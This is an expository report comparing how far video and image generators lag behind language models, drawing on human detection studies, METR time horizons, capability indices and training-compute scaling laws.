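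Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 real and 18 generated video clips. Participants correctly identified clips as real or generated 60% of the time overall. The generated clips came from three methods: making a video from text, animating a still image, and outpainting, which extends a video beyond its original edges. The study used Veo 3, LTX Video and Wan VACE, apparently one for each method, so differences between the methods may be due to the models.

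A much larger study, *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), collected 53,550 judgments of 17,850 videos from nine generators and real sources. Three people reviewed each video. They could answer "uncertain", which did not count as correct, so random guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time instead of half.

Accuracy on generated items alone can mislead, because it depends partly on how readily people call anything generated. Someone who gives that answer every time will catch every generated item. The last column of the table gives a fairer measure, which is how much more often people say "generated" about generated items than about real ones. This difference is zero for guessing and 100 points for perfect judgment. The figures for photographs come from *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025).

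| What people judged | Right on generated items | Right on real items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 84.7% | 85.7% | 70 points |
| Photographs of everyday scenes | 58.3% | 80.1% | 38 points |
| Photographs of special scenes | 39.6% | 79.4% | 19 points |
| Videos of crisis events | 60.3% | 71.9% | 38 points |
| Video made from a still image | 79% | 64% | 43 points |
| Video extended by outpainting | 49% | 64% | 13 points |
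| Video made from text | 43% | 64% | 7 points |

People were slightly better than chance at telling videos made from text apart from real clips. They called 43% of the videos made from text generated, compared with 36% of the real clips. They did considerably better than chance on photographs of special scenes, even though they recognised a smaller share of the generated images.

The table can't show whether images or videos are more convincing in general, because the studies used different generators, subjects and viewers. It does show that detection and in-context learning give very different estimates of how far video is behind language. Judged by in-context learning, video was six and a half years behind. For detection, the relevant models are GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, and Veo 3, which came out in May. If near-chance detection marks a shared stage, and Veo 3 made the clips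 from text, video reached that stage about three months after language.

### Chance-level detection in a chat, a picture and a clip

In a chat, a suspicious judge can change the subject, set a trap or return to something said earlier, and the system needs a plausible reply each time. This makes passing harder than producing one convincing paragraph. However, the system only has to resemble an ordinary person making small talk, and solving a difficult equation instantly might give it away. GPT-4.5's score doubled when its instructions changed, although its underlying abilities stayed the same. Morris and colleagues argue that in practice the Turing test often shows how easy people are to fool.

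Viewers can't ask a photograph questions, and they compare a generated one with what a camera produces. If they can't tell the two apart, the generator has matched the camera's realism, but this is little evidence that it can match a skilled illustrator, or a photographer's choice of subject and moment. Drawings and paintings would allow a more direct comparison with human skill. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which people could generally recognise AI artworks, with moderate accuracy.

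A picture can also pass the test without matching the user's request. If someone asks for three pigs and gets a convincing picture of two, viewers who never saw the request won't notice the mistake. Experimenters can also discard failures before the test. Pavão's result shows that Midjourney can make pictures that people mistake for photographs, but not how often it does.

A ten-second clip has to be convincing in about 240 frames and in the movement between them. Real footage never shows a hand passing through a cup, so one such moment is enough to show that a clip was generated. Suppose a generator has a 5% chance of making a visible mistake in any given second, independently of the others. A one-second clip would then have a 95% chance of being free of mistakes, a ten-second clip 60% (0.95¹⁰) and a one-minute clip only 5% (0.95⁶⁰). Ten-second clips are therefore a stricter test of consistency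 than still pictures, but passing with them gives little reason to expect success with a whole scene. Mistakes in a conversation are less revealing, because people also contradict themselves and forget what they said.

The result also depends on the condition of the picture and the experience of the viewer. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* reports that people did worse after images had been sent over the internet or re-digitised, so losing quality can make a generated picture harder to detect. Seeing a few examples raised the share of generated images that people recognised from 42.1% to 55.9%. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) found that training helped professionals too. The same image generator could therefore pass a detection test one year and fail it the next because viewers had learned what to look for.

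## Task length and statistical scales that span several domains

Researchers can also measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people to complete. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, rates language models this way on software work. If the method also worked for images and video, models that generate them could be compared with language models on a single scale in hours. For example, an image model might manage six-hour tasks while a language model manages twelve-hour ones.

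### METR's time horizon

The 50% time horizon, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, is the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Agents then attempt the same tasks several times each, and METR fits a curve to the results:

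p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

The agent's chance of success, p, is 50% when the time a human needs for the task, t, equals the horizon, h. Each doubling of t divides the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by e^b, where b is the slope. On METR's software tasks the slope averages about 0.6, so each doubling divides the odds by about 1.8.

The horizon is informative only if the slope is steep enough. Both agents in this table have a horizon of one hour:

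| Human time for the task | Success with slope 0.6 | Success with slope 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% | 55% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 45% |
| 16 hours | 8% | 40% |

A 16-hour task is four doublings longer than the one-hour horizon, so the values in the last row are 1/(1 + e^2.4) and 1/(1 + e^0.4). For the agent with the steeper slope, one hour roughly separates the tasks it usually completes from those it usually fails. The agent with the shallower slope does nearly as well on 16-hour tasks as on 15-minute ones, so calling it a one-hour agent would be misleading. It would reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person a quarter of a second, compared with twelve minutes for the first agent.

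A shallow slope also makes the horizon unstable. Suppose an update raises each agent's success on one-hour tasks from 50% to 60% and improves its odds by the same factor at every length. The first agent's horizon grows to about an hour and 36 minutes, while the second agent's grows to almost 17 hours.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimated the time horizon of the original GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes, GPT-5 at 3 hours 34 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes. The horizon of the leading models had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The scale is least certain for the longest tasks, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The strongest models are close to saturating this benchmark, as they are with others.

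Equal steps on METR's chart may not be equal gains either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

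### Horizons in other domains

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. Many of them had only one published overall score for each model, which isn't enough to estimate both the horizon h and the slope b. For these, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and searched for the horizon that would produce the published score. Where METR could estimate the slope, it excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25.

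In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. When agents had to operate a computer or a website, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. METR put computer use about two years behind. A fiftyfold gap is 5.6 doublings, which take just under two years at four months each. Self-driving improved more slowly, and the horizon of Tesla's system doubled about every 20 months.

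People who compare video with language models want to measure a lag of this kind, but it need not reflect general ability. In one test of computer use, more than 75% of a sample of failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks, so an agent that plans well can still have a short time horizon because it clicks inaccurately.

The method failed for video understanding, where models answer questions about existing videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If the typical lengths in these groups were one minute and 45 minutes, the slope was only about 0.14. METR extrapolated that the model's accuracy would fall below 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes.

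METR checked whether long irrelevant stretches explained the weak relationship. Using a benchmark that marks the relevant segments of each video, it compared the total length of those segments with GPT-4o-mini's accuracy and found little or no relationship. METR suspects that questions about long videos take about as many steps to answer as questions about short ones. Video length is also a poor measure of how long a person would take to answer, because a person can skip to the right scene. METR could not find data on human answer times to test instead.

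These results concern models from early 2025 and earlier, and they cover understanding video rather than generating it. Shallow slopes may not be limited to video. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a later study of language models, uses 60,845 evaluations of AI on labour-market tasks and reports a shallower slope than METR's. It finds that errors in the time estimates are unlikely to explain the shallower slope.

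### Is a six-hour picture harder for a model?

An image generator can produce in seconds a picture that would take an illustrator six hours. Its speed does not affect its time horizon, which depends on how often it succeeds. The horizon is meaningful only if the generator fails more often on pictures that take an illustrator six hours than on those that take ten minutes.

The time a person needs to draw something may not predict how hard it is for an image model. Illustrators spend many hours on shading, hair and leaves, which image models draw well, and a diffusion model can use the same number of denoising steps for a detailed portrait as for a simple sketch. A person can draw seven plain pigs in a few minutes, but a model may draw six. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of six-hour portraits and 60% of ten-minute counting sketches. The slope is then negative, meaning that success rises with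 task length. The fitted curve crosses 50% at about four and a half minutes and predicts a lower success rate for anything quicker to draw.

The time a person needs to draw a picture might predict how difficult it is for a model within a narrower group of pictures. A street scene with ten particular people takes longer to draw than one with two, and it gives a model more chances to make a mistake. But the number of people would be a simpler measure of that difficulty.

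How long a person takes to make a picture also depends on the tools. A photographer can capture a street in a hundredth of a second, while a painter might need a week for an equally realistic view. One of Nguyen and Fithian's conditions for a valid scale is that the measure of difficulty should have the same objective meaning for every task. METR comes close to meeting this condition for software, since its experts and agents generally get the same instructions and tools. Measuring difficulty by the fee for a commissioned picture would avoid the need to time anyone, but prices were a poor guide even for software. METR found that the price of a job, on a test made from freelance software jobs, did not significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

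A long film seems a better candidate, because making one takes weeks. METR counts work as one long task only if it can't easily be divided into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By this rule, a montage of a hundred unrelated shots is a hundred short tasks, while a story whose actors, rooms and props have to match across a hundred shots is closer to one long task. Researchers could measure a time horizon on such work for an agent that plans the shots, generates them and repairs mismatches, but the result would partly reflect the ability of the language model doing the planning.

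Measures other than human time fit the generator itself better. Nguyen and Fithian point out that any property of a task that predicts how hard it is for AI could replace human time, and that human time may not be the best choice in robotics.

For pictures, task length could be measured by the number of constraints in the prompt. The best model on GenEval 2 gets 85.3% of elements right, so if errors are independent, its chance of getting a whole prompt right falls to 50% at about 4.4 elements. A model that got 95% of elements right would reach that point at 13.5 elements, and one that got 99% right would reach it at 69. Success falls reliably as constraints are added, but it may not do so as drawing time increases. The prompts would still have to be of a consistent kind, since placing one object behind another may be harder than making an object red.

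For video, a natural measure is how long a clip stays free of visible mistakes. METR measured self-driving in much the same way, multiplying the average driving time between human takeovers by ln 2 (about 0.69) to get the length of drive with a 50% chance of success. If a video model made a visible mistake every 20 seconds on average, about half of its 14-second clips would have none. The longest clip a service allows doesn't show how much of the clip is right.

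The calculation assumes that mistakes occur at a constant rate. This might not hold for a model that denoises all frames together, so testers should measure clips of several lengths. They should also keep the content similar, because a minute of a still lake is much easier to generate than a minute of a crowded dance floor.

These measures would show how fast image or video generation is improving, but not whether 14 seconds of consistent video is more or less advanced than five hours of programming, because the two durations measure different things.

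### Item response models and the Epoch Capabilities Index

An item response model avoids the need to choose a unit in advance, because it estimates difficulty from the results themselves. The method comes from educational testing. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) explains it with 200 students who take a 50-question mathematics exam. The share of correct answers depends on how hard the questions happened to be, so the model gives each student an ability θ and each question a difficulty d and a slope a, and estimates all of them together:

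p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − d)))

In an item response model, a student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. METR's formula is a special case in which ability θ is log₂ h and difficulty d is log₂ t. METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes people, whereas an ordinary item response model infers it from which test-takers succeed on which questions.

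In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches. They estimated task difficulty from AI results on METR's tasks and four other benchmarks, then compared the estimates for METR's tasks with human times. The fit was close (R² = 0.81, where 1 would be perfect), and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. They used this relationship to predict human times for tasks outside METR's set. For a collection of cybersecurity challenges, 92.3% of the predictions were between half and twice the recorded time.

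The same method could assign a number of hours to a difficult picture prompt if some models had attempted both the prompt and METR's tasks. A rating of five hours would mean that models fail the prompt as often as they fail five-hour software tasks, even if an illustrator could finish it in ten minutes.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the formula to whole benchmarks rather than single questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* because most benchmarks separate models only for a year or two. Very weak models all score near zero, and later ones all near 100%. The index joins easy and hard benchmarks so that it can compare models released years apart. It now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

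A benchmark's slope shows how quickly scores rise with ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 points. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a model's ability must rise by about 35 points to take its expected score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, the same gain takes about 13 points. ARC-AGI is therefore better at distinguishing models near that difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

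The scale's zero point is arbitrary, as it is with arena ratings. Its unit is also arbitrary because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving the slopes leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 on its index is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) objects that the statistical model's assumptions determine the size of the intervals, as with IQ. The index does agree with METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85. This supports the index as a measure of language models on tasks like METR's, but it doesn't show that equal rises in the index are equal gains in capability, since Nguyen and Fithian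 found uneven steps in the time horizon too.

### How linking works

Putting two tests on one scale requires shared questions or shared test-takers. Suppose model A scores 50% on test X and model B scores 50% on test Y. A's ability then equals X's difficulty, and B's ability equals Y's difficulty. But we can't tell from these scores which test is harder, because adding ten to both B's ability and Y's difficulty would fit the results equally well.

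Testing a third model, C, on both X and Y can settle the comparison. If C scores 73% on X and 27% on Y, and both slopes are 1, its ability is one unit above the difficulty of X and one unit below that of Y. Test Y is therefore two units harder than X, and B is two units more able than A. Shared questions can also link the tests. If A and B answer the same ten questions, their scores on those questions show which is more able, and this determines the difficulty of the rest of each test.

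More shared results make the link more reliable. Epoch AI leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark scores. Its list of benchmarks includes tests of image understanding, such as VPCT, which covers the physics of simple scenes, but none of image or video generation. Epoch AI also excludes arena ratings because they don't lie between 0 and 1. GenEval 2 and VBVR-Pro would meet this requirement because their scores do.

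Epoch AI has extended the index to a new domain before. Its *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate index for cybersecurity, a subject the main collection of benchmarks barely covers. Epoch AI added 34 cybersecurity benchmarks and refitted everything, which was possible because the same language models had been tested on both the cybersecurity benchmarks and the main collection.

A picture index built this way could not show which modality has improved faster. Epoch AI rescales each domain's index so that the two reference models stay at 130 and 150, which makes all the domains rise at the same overall pace. Such an index can show that one company's models are unusually good at mathematics, or that a domain has suddenly improved, but not long-term differences in speed between domains.

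### Could models that write and draw link the scales?

Models that produce text as well as images or video, such as BAGEL, SenseNova and Gemini Omni, could be tested in both domains to link their scales. Most dedicated image generators can't provide this link because they can't answer text questions. A chatbot that passes requests to a separate image model is a poor choice because its two scores would come from different models.

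Questions that can be answered in either text or images could also link the two on one scale. BAGEL, for example, could answer most of Chu and colleagues' card questions in text but none by drawing the answer directly. A linked scale could treat BAGEL writing and BAGEL drawing as two test-takers and would put the second far below the first. But a score of zero gives only an upper limit on drawing ability, so the scale couldn't show how far below. BAGEL also did well on GenEval's simple picture prompts, so a link based on written questions would make its drawing look much weaker than a link based on ordinary picture prompts would.

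A deeper problem is that the ECI assumes one underlying ability. Suppose two models that write and draw both score 50% on a text test, but one scores 50% and the other 88% on a picture test with the same slope of 1. Linking the tests through the first model gives them equal difficulty, while linking them through the second makes the picture test two units easier. An image generator that scores 50% on the picture test would be level with both models under the first link and two units below them under the second. If a single ability governed writing and drawing, both links would give the same result, apart from random error.

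The assumption works fairly well among tests of language models. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means two benchmarks rank the models identically. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. But Epoch AI warns in *Benchmark scores are well correlated* that correlations are higher when the models are years apart, because such models differ on almost any task. Text and image scores would also correlate if both had improved since 2022 for unrelated reasons. A fair test would compare models released at about the same time.

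Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one dimension captures about half of the variation in models' benchmark scores. A weaker second dimension separates models that are good at working as agents from models that are better at vision and mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models were at the agent end, which Epoch AI takes as a sign of the company's priorities. Skill at understanding pictures can therefore diverge from skill at operating software, even among models built by similar methods, and skill at producing pictures may diverge further from both.

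Epoch AI gives two possible reasons why one dimension explains so much. A single ability may govern very different tasks, so that improving it improves them all. Or the abilities may be separate, and developers work on all of them at once because customers want them. Both would produce similar scores, but only the first would give reason to expect a lasting link between writing and drawing. In the second case, the link would depend on how much effort companies put into each, and it would break when a company such as OpenAI moved computing capacity from video to coding.

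Adding people as shared test-takers may not help build a scale that spans domains, even though almost everyone can both write and draw. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) shows why. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, while many models do the reverse. No single ranking can reproduce both patterns, so the paper uses four abilities, which it calls fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than a single index did.

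Estimating separate abilities requires more data. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities until the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

A statistical model that treats writing and drawing as separate abilities would give each system two scores. It would provide no way to convert one score into the other, but it could estimate how strongly the two are correlated. The most useful data would be writing and drawing scores for a dozen or more systems trained jointly on text and images and released within a few months of one another. If the systems that scored highest on writing also scored highest on drawing, a common scale would be easier to defend.

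## Training compute and scaling laws as a yardstick

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers use to train a model, has a unit that means the same thing for text and for video, unlike scores, ratings and task lengths. A multiplication is the same operation whether a network is predicting a word or removing noise from a frame. Readers can therefore look up which language model took as much compute as a given video model, and use it to mark the video model's stage of development.

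For a transformer, researchers usually estimate compute C from the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D:

C ≈ 6·N·D

For each token, a model performs about one multiplication and one addition per weight to make a prediction, and working out how to correct the weights takes about twice as many operations. Training therefore takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight per token. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. If a company publishes hardware figures instead of weight and token counts, researchers multiply the hours of chip time by the chip's peak speed and by the share of that speed the training achieved.

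### From similar budgets to a large gap

Epoch AI found that the largest vision and language models used similar amounts of training compute before 2020. In late 2019, training the language model T5-11B took 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, and training the image classifier Noisy Student took 2.6 × 10²². Language models then pulled ahead, and by March 2023 GPT-4 had taken about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 110 times as much as ViT-22B, the largest vision model of the time. Most of these vision models recognise images rather than generate them. According to Epoch AI, separate vision models never caught up because the largest models began to handle text and images together.

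Image and video generators also used less training compute than the language models of their day. By Epoch AI's estimates, training the first DALL·E took 4.7 × 10²² FLOP in January 2021, about a seventh of GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³. Google's image generator Parti took 5.1 × 10²³ in June 2022, more than GPT-3 but a fifth of what Google had just used for its language model PaLM. In 2024, Meta used 24 times as much compute for Llama 3.1-405B as for its video generator, Movie Gen Video. Google and Meta had enough chips to train larger visual models but chose to use them for language models.

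The best estimates of training compute for the leading commercial video models are little more than guesses. Epoch AI judged from user preferences and company resources that Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3 used more compute than Movie Gen. It put all three above 10²⁵ FLOP but marked them as speculative. It described Movie Gen's compute as slightly under 10²⁵ FLOP, but another of its lists gives 1.6 × 10²⁴. If the lower figure is right, a model could use five times as much compute as Movie Gen and still fall short of 10²⁵.

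A compute estimate made this way also can't be used to judge a model's maturity, because it is based on the quality of the model's videos and the reasoning would be circular.

Other indirect evidence suggests lower figures. In mid-2024, Interconnects' *Text-to-video AI models are already abundant, but the products?* noted that several companies had nearly matched Sora within months, and concluded that such models must need far less compute than the leading language models. Epoch AI's lists date from 2025, so they have no figures for Gemini Omni or Seedance 2.5.

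### Placing Seaweed-7B between GPT-3 and GPT-4

ByteDance published unusually full details of one video generator. According to *Seaweed-7B* (2025), training took 665,000 hours on H100 chips from Nvidia, at 38% of their peak speed. Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026), in *Measured from the feed*, give that peak as 989 × 10¹² operations a second. The training compute was therefore:

665,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.38 ≈ 9.0 × 10²³ FLOP

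Seaweed-7B's training compute is about three times GPT-3's and a twenty-third of GPT-4's. On a logarithmic scale, it lies a quarter of the way from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and halfway from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5. The result hardly depends on the utilisation figure, since 30% would give 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP and 45% would give 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Seaweed-7B was also the median of the video models that Coignion and colleagues surveyed. They used a range of 130 to 1,800 megawatt-hours for one training run. At Seaweed-7B's efficiency, that is 2.5 × 10²³ to 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or from just below GPT-3's training compute to just above GPT-3.5's.

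The same calculation works for two other models if they also ran at 38% of peak speed. *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025) reports 4,160 days of chip time on H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s, costing about $200,000. *Chimera* (Ge, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a budget of about 12,400 H100 days for the image generator Z-Image-Turbo.

| Model | Produces | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate |
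|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Text | 1.9 × 10²¹ | Epoch AI |
| DALL·E | Images | 4.7 × 10²² | Epoch AI |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | Video | About 1.4 × 10²³ | Chip time, assumed utilisation |
| GPT-3 | Text | 3.1 × 10²³ | Epoch AI |
| Z-Image-Turbo | Images | About 4 × 10²³ | Chip time, assumed utilisation |
| Parti | Images | 5.1 × 10²³ | Epoch AI |
| Seaweed-7B | Video | 9.0 × 10²³ | Chip time, reported utilisation |
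| Movie Gen Video | Video | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | Epoch AI |
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | Epoch AI |
| GPT-4 | Text | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI |
| Sora, Veo 2, Veo 3 | Video | Above 10²⁵ | Guess from quality and company resources |
| Grok 4 | Text | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI |

### What scaling laws predict

Equal compute would be good evidence of equal maturity if compute had the same effect in every modality. Researchers study its effect with scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, data or compute. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained transformers on images, video and mathematics problems and compared them with OpenAI's language models. One form of law fitted every kind of data:

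L(C) = L∞ + (C₀/C)^α

L∞ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute because the data are partly unpredictable. The second term is the reducible loss. C₀ is a constant that sets the scale, and a larger α means the reducible loss falls faster as compute grows.

A recent law for a video diffusion model shows how the formula works. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) reports the following fit for videos of driving, with C in units of 10¹² operations:

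L(C) = 0.0522 + 0.5955 × C^−0.154

For a planned run of 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, the formula gives a loss of 0.0522 + 0.0232 = 0.0754. Ten times as much compute would lower the second term by 30%, to 0.0162, but the total by only 9%. The first term, more than two thirds of the loss, is irreducible because the original video can't be recovered exactly from a noisy version.

The constants in Henighan and colleagues' laws differed widely:

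| Data | Irreducible loss per token | Exponent α | Effect of ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.19 | Reducible loss falls 35% |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 2.64 | 0.16 | Reducible loss falls 31% |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.21 | 0.10 | Reducible loss falls 21% |
| Video, 16 compressed frames | 0.95 | 0.14 | Reducible loss falls 28% |
| Text | None fitted | 0.048 | Total loss falls 10% |

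The three image rows use the same photographs shrunk to different sizes, so there is no single exponent for images. The exponent for text is not comparable with the others, because even the largest language models of 2020 gave no meaningful estimate of the irreducible loss. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study did estimate it, and the results imply an exponent of about 0.15 for the reducible loss in text.

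Laws for diffusion transformers now give similar numbers. Ge and colleagues at Adobe fitted the loss to model size and data together. For video at 180p, they found:

L(N, D) = 0.124 + 8.07/N^0.330 + 145.2/D^0.394

If developers split compute optimally between model size and data, this implies a compute exponent of about 0.18. The corresponding law for images implies about 0.16. The losses measure different things, so similar exponents don't mean that compute brings equal progress in text, images and video. A language model's loss is an amount of information, while a diffusion model's is a squared error that depends on how the developers weight the noise levels. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (2025) reports an exponent of only 0.014 with a different weighting and a different family of image models.

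The best balance between model size and training data also differs. The Chinchilla study recommended about 20 training tokens per weight for language models. *Abra* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found an optimum of about 200 image tokens per weight for image generators with 60 million to 2 billion weights. With Seaweed-7B's training compute, the language rule gives a model with 87 billion weights, while the image rule gives one with 27 billion, trained on about three times as many tokens.

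For models that train on several modalities, there may be no single best way to divide training between them. Ge and colleagues tried mixtures of one to five images per video clip. Loss on images was lowest with about four images per clip at 10¹⁸ FLOP and three at 10¹⁹. Loss on video was always lowest with one image per clip, the smallest share of images they tried. Even Seaweed-7B, which its developers present as a video model, trained only on images for the first 37.5% of its pre-training steps. A model's total training compute does not show how much of it went into learning about motion.

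### Detail that viewers do not notice

Much of a visual model's training goes into detail that matters little to users. Henighan and colleagues estimated that a 32 × 32 pixel image contains about 6,800 nats of unpredictable information, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. Their largest models, with about a billion weights, got only about 8 nats of information about the image from its caption. A model that ignored the caption would have a loss only about 0.1% higher, but it couldn't produce a picture of a dog on request. Text has less detail of this kind, because readers see every word.

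Those models predicted individual pixels. Today's generators reduce the problem by working in a latent space, which discards some of the fine detail before training starts. Small reductions in loss can also matter a great deal. When Henighan and colleagues trained their image models further to recognise objects, recognition kept improving with model size even after the loss in generating images had almost stopped falling.

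The clearest evidence that loss can mislead comes from Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning*. They trained video models to show a 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube going through nine specified turns. The camera shows three faces, so the model has to keep track of stickers that move out of view and return. In one example, a model drew a convincing cube after 0.034 petaflop-days of compute (one petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations) but needed 0.57, about 17 times as much, before it first got every visible sticker right.

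Lower loss did not always mean more correct stickers. After 1.5 million training videos, a model with a billion weights had a lower loss than one with 70 million, but it got all the visible stickers right after only 3.7% of turns, compared with 41.0% for the smaller model. With more training, the larger model overtook the smaller one and reached 83.7% at 3.14 petaflop-days.

Guo and colleagues then gave the same puzzle to a small transformer as a list of sticker colours instead of a video. It learned sequences of 20 turns and got the final colours right 99.9% of the time, using about 0.0004 petaflop-days. The billion-weight video model used almost 8,000 times as much compute and was less accurate on a shorter task. Most of its compute must have gone into drawing or working out the colours from pictures. A video model trained with as much compute as GPT-3 may therefore have learned far less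 about how things change.

Part of the difference between language and video models may come from diffusion rather than from the kind of data. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) re-examines an earlier estimate that diffusion models need 16 times as much compute as next-token models to reach the same loss on text. In its own experiments, diffusion also needed more compute.

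### Progress in methods and later training

Even among language models, equal compute does not mean equal ability. Megatron-Turing NLG, from October 2021, took 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, close to Seaweed-7B's total. Llama 2-70B, from July 2023, took 8.1 × 10²³. *ÜberWeb* (2026) calculates that Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, also took 8.6 × 10²³. Megatron-Turing has 530 billion weights, so its compute implies about 270 billion training tokens, while Qwen3-4B has 4 billion weights and trained on 36 trillion tokens. Qwen3-4B can also work through a problem in writing before it answers, which developers had not trained language models to do in 2021. Compute alone could therefore match Seaweed-7B with a language model from 2021, 2023 or 2025.

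Methods for images and video have also improved. Ge and colleagues trained a model based on the design of Wan 2.1, a video generator from early 2025, and compared it with their own design on the same data. Their design reached the same loss with 6.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a seventh of the 4.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP the Wan-based model needed. The largest gain came from a better way of choosing learning rates and other training settings for large models. *Mirai* (2026) reports that an image generator reached the same FID with 9.4 times less compute, because it needed a tenth as many passes through the data, though each pass took slightly more compute.

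Seaweed-7B used methods that did not exist when OpenAI trained GPT-3, including some developed for language models. Comparing the two models by training compute therefore probably understates Seaweed-7B's progress. A fair adjustment would require knowing how much less compute a 2025 method needs than a 2020 method to make equally good video, but nobody trained a comparable video generator in 2020.

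Compute totals are also a poor measure of what happens after pre-training. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek-V3, a language model, at 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, at 4.0 × 10²⁴. The additional training used only 18% more compute but turned an ordinary chatbot into a model that could reason at length. InstructGPT's additional training used only about 3% as much compute as GPT-3's, yet it made the model much better at following instructions. Neither increase in compute would be noticeable on a chart where each step is a factor of ten.

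ByteDance further trained Seaweed-7B on 700,000 videos that people had selected for beauty and visual quality. This improved colour and composition but often made movement worse. Annotators then picked the best and worst of four generated clips for each prompt, and training on those choices corrected much of this problem. None of this later training taught the model to solve problems step by step, so a language model with the same total compute could have been trained very differently.

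### Room for growth

Even if compute is a poor measure of a model's maturity, it can still show how much further developers could scale up. Grok 4 took about 310 times as much training compute as Movie Gen and 560 times as much as Seaweed-7B, so a company could train a video model with hundreds of times more compute than either without exceeding what others have already used for language models. Developers of leading language models have much less room to scale up, because they would have to build new data centres before they could train a model with 300 times Grok 4's compute.

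It is uncertain how much better such a video model would be. With an exponent of 0.18, 300 times the compute would lower the reducible loss by about 64%. But Ge and colleagues' video experiments used only 180p clips and stopped at about 10²¹ FLOP, so applying their law at Grok 4's level means extrapolating by a factor of about 500,000. Lower loss also might not improve reasoning. Guo and colleagues estimated how much compute their cube videos would need to be 98% accurate, but fits to different parts of the same data gave widely different answers.

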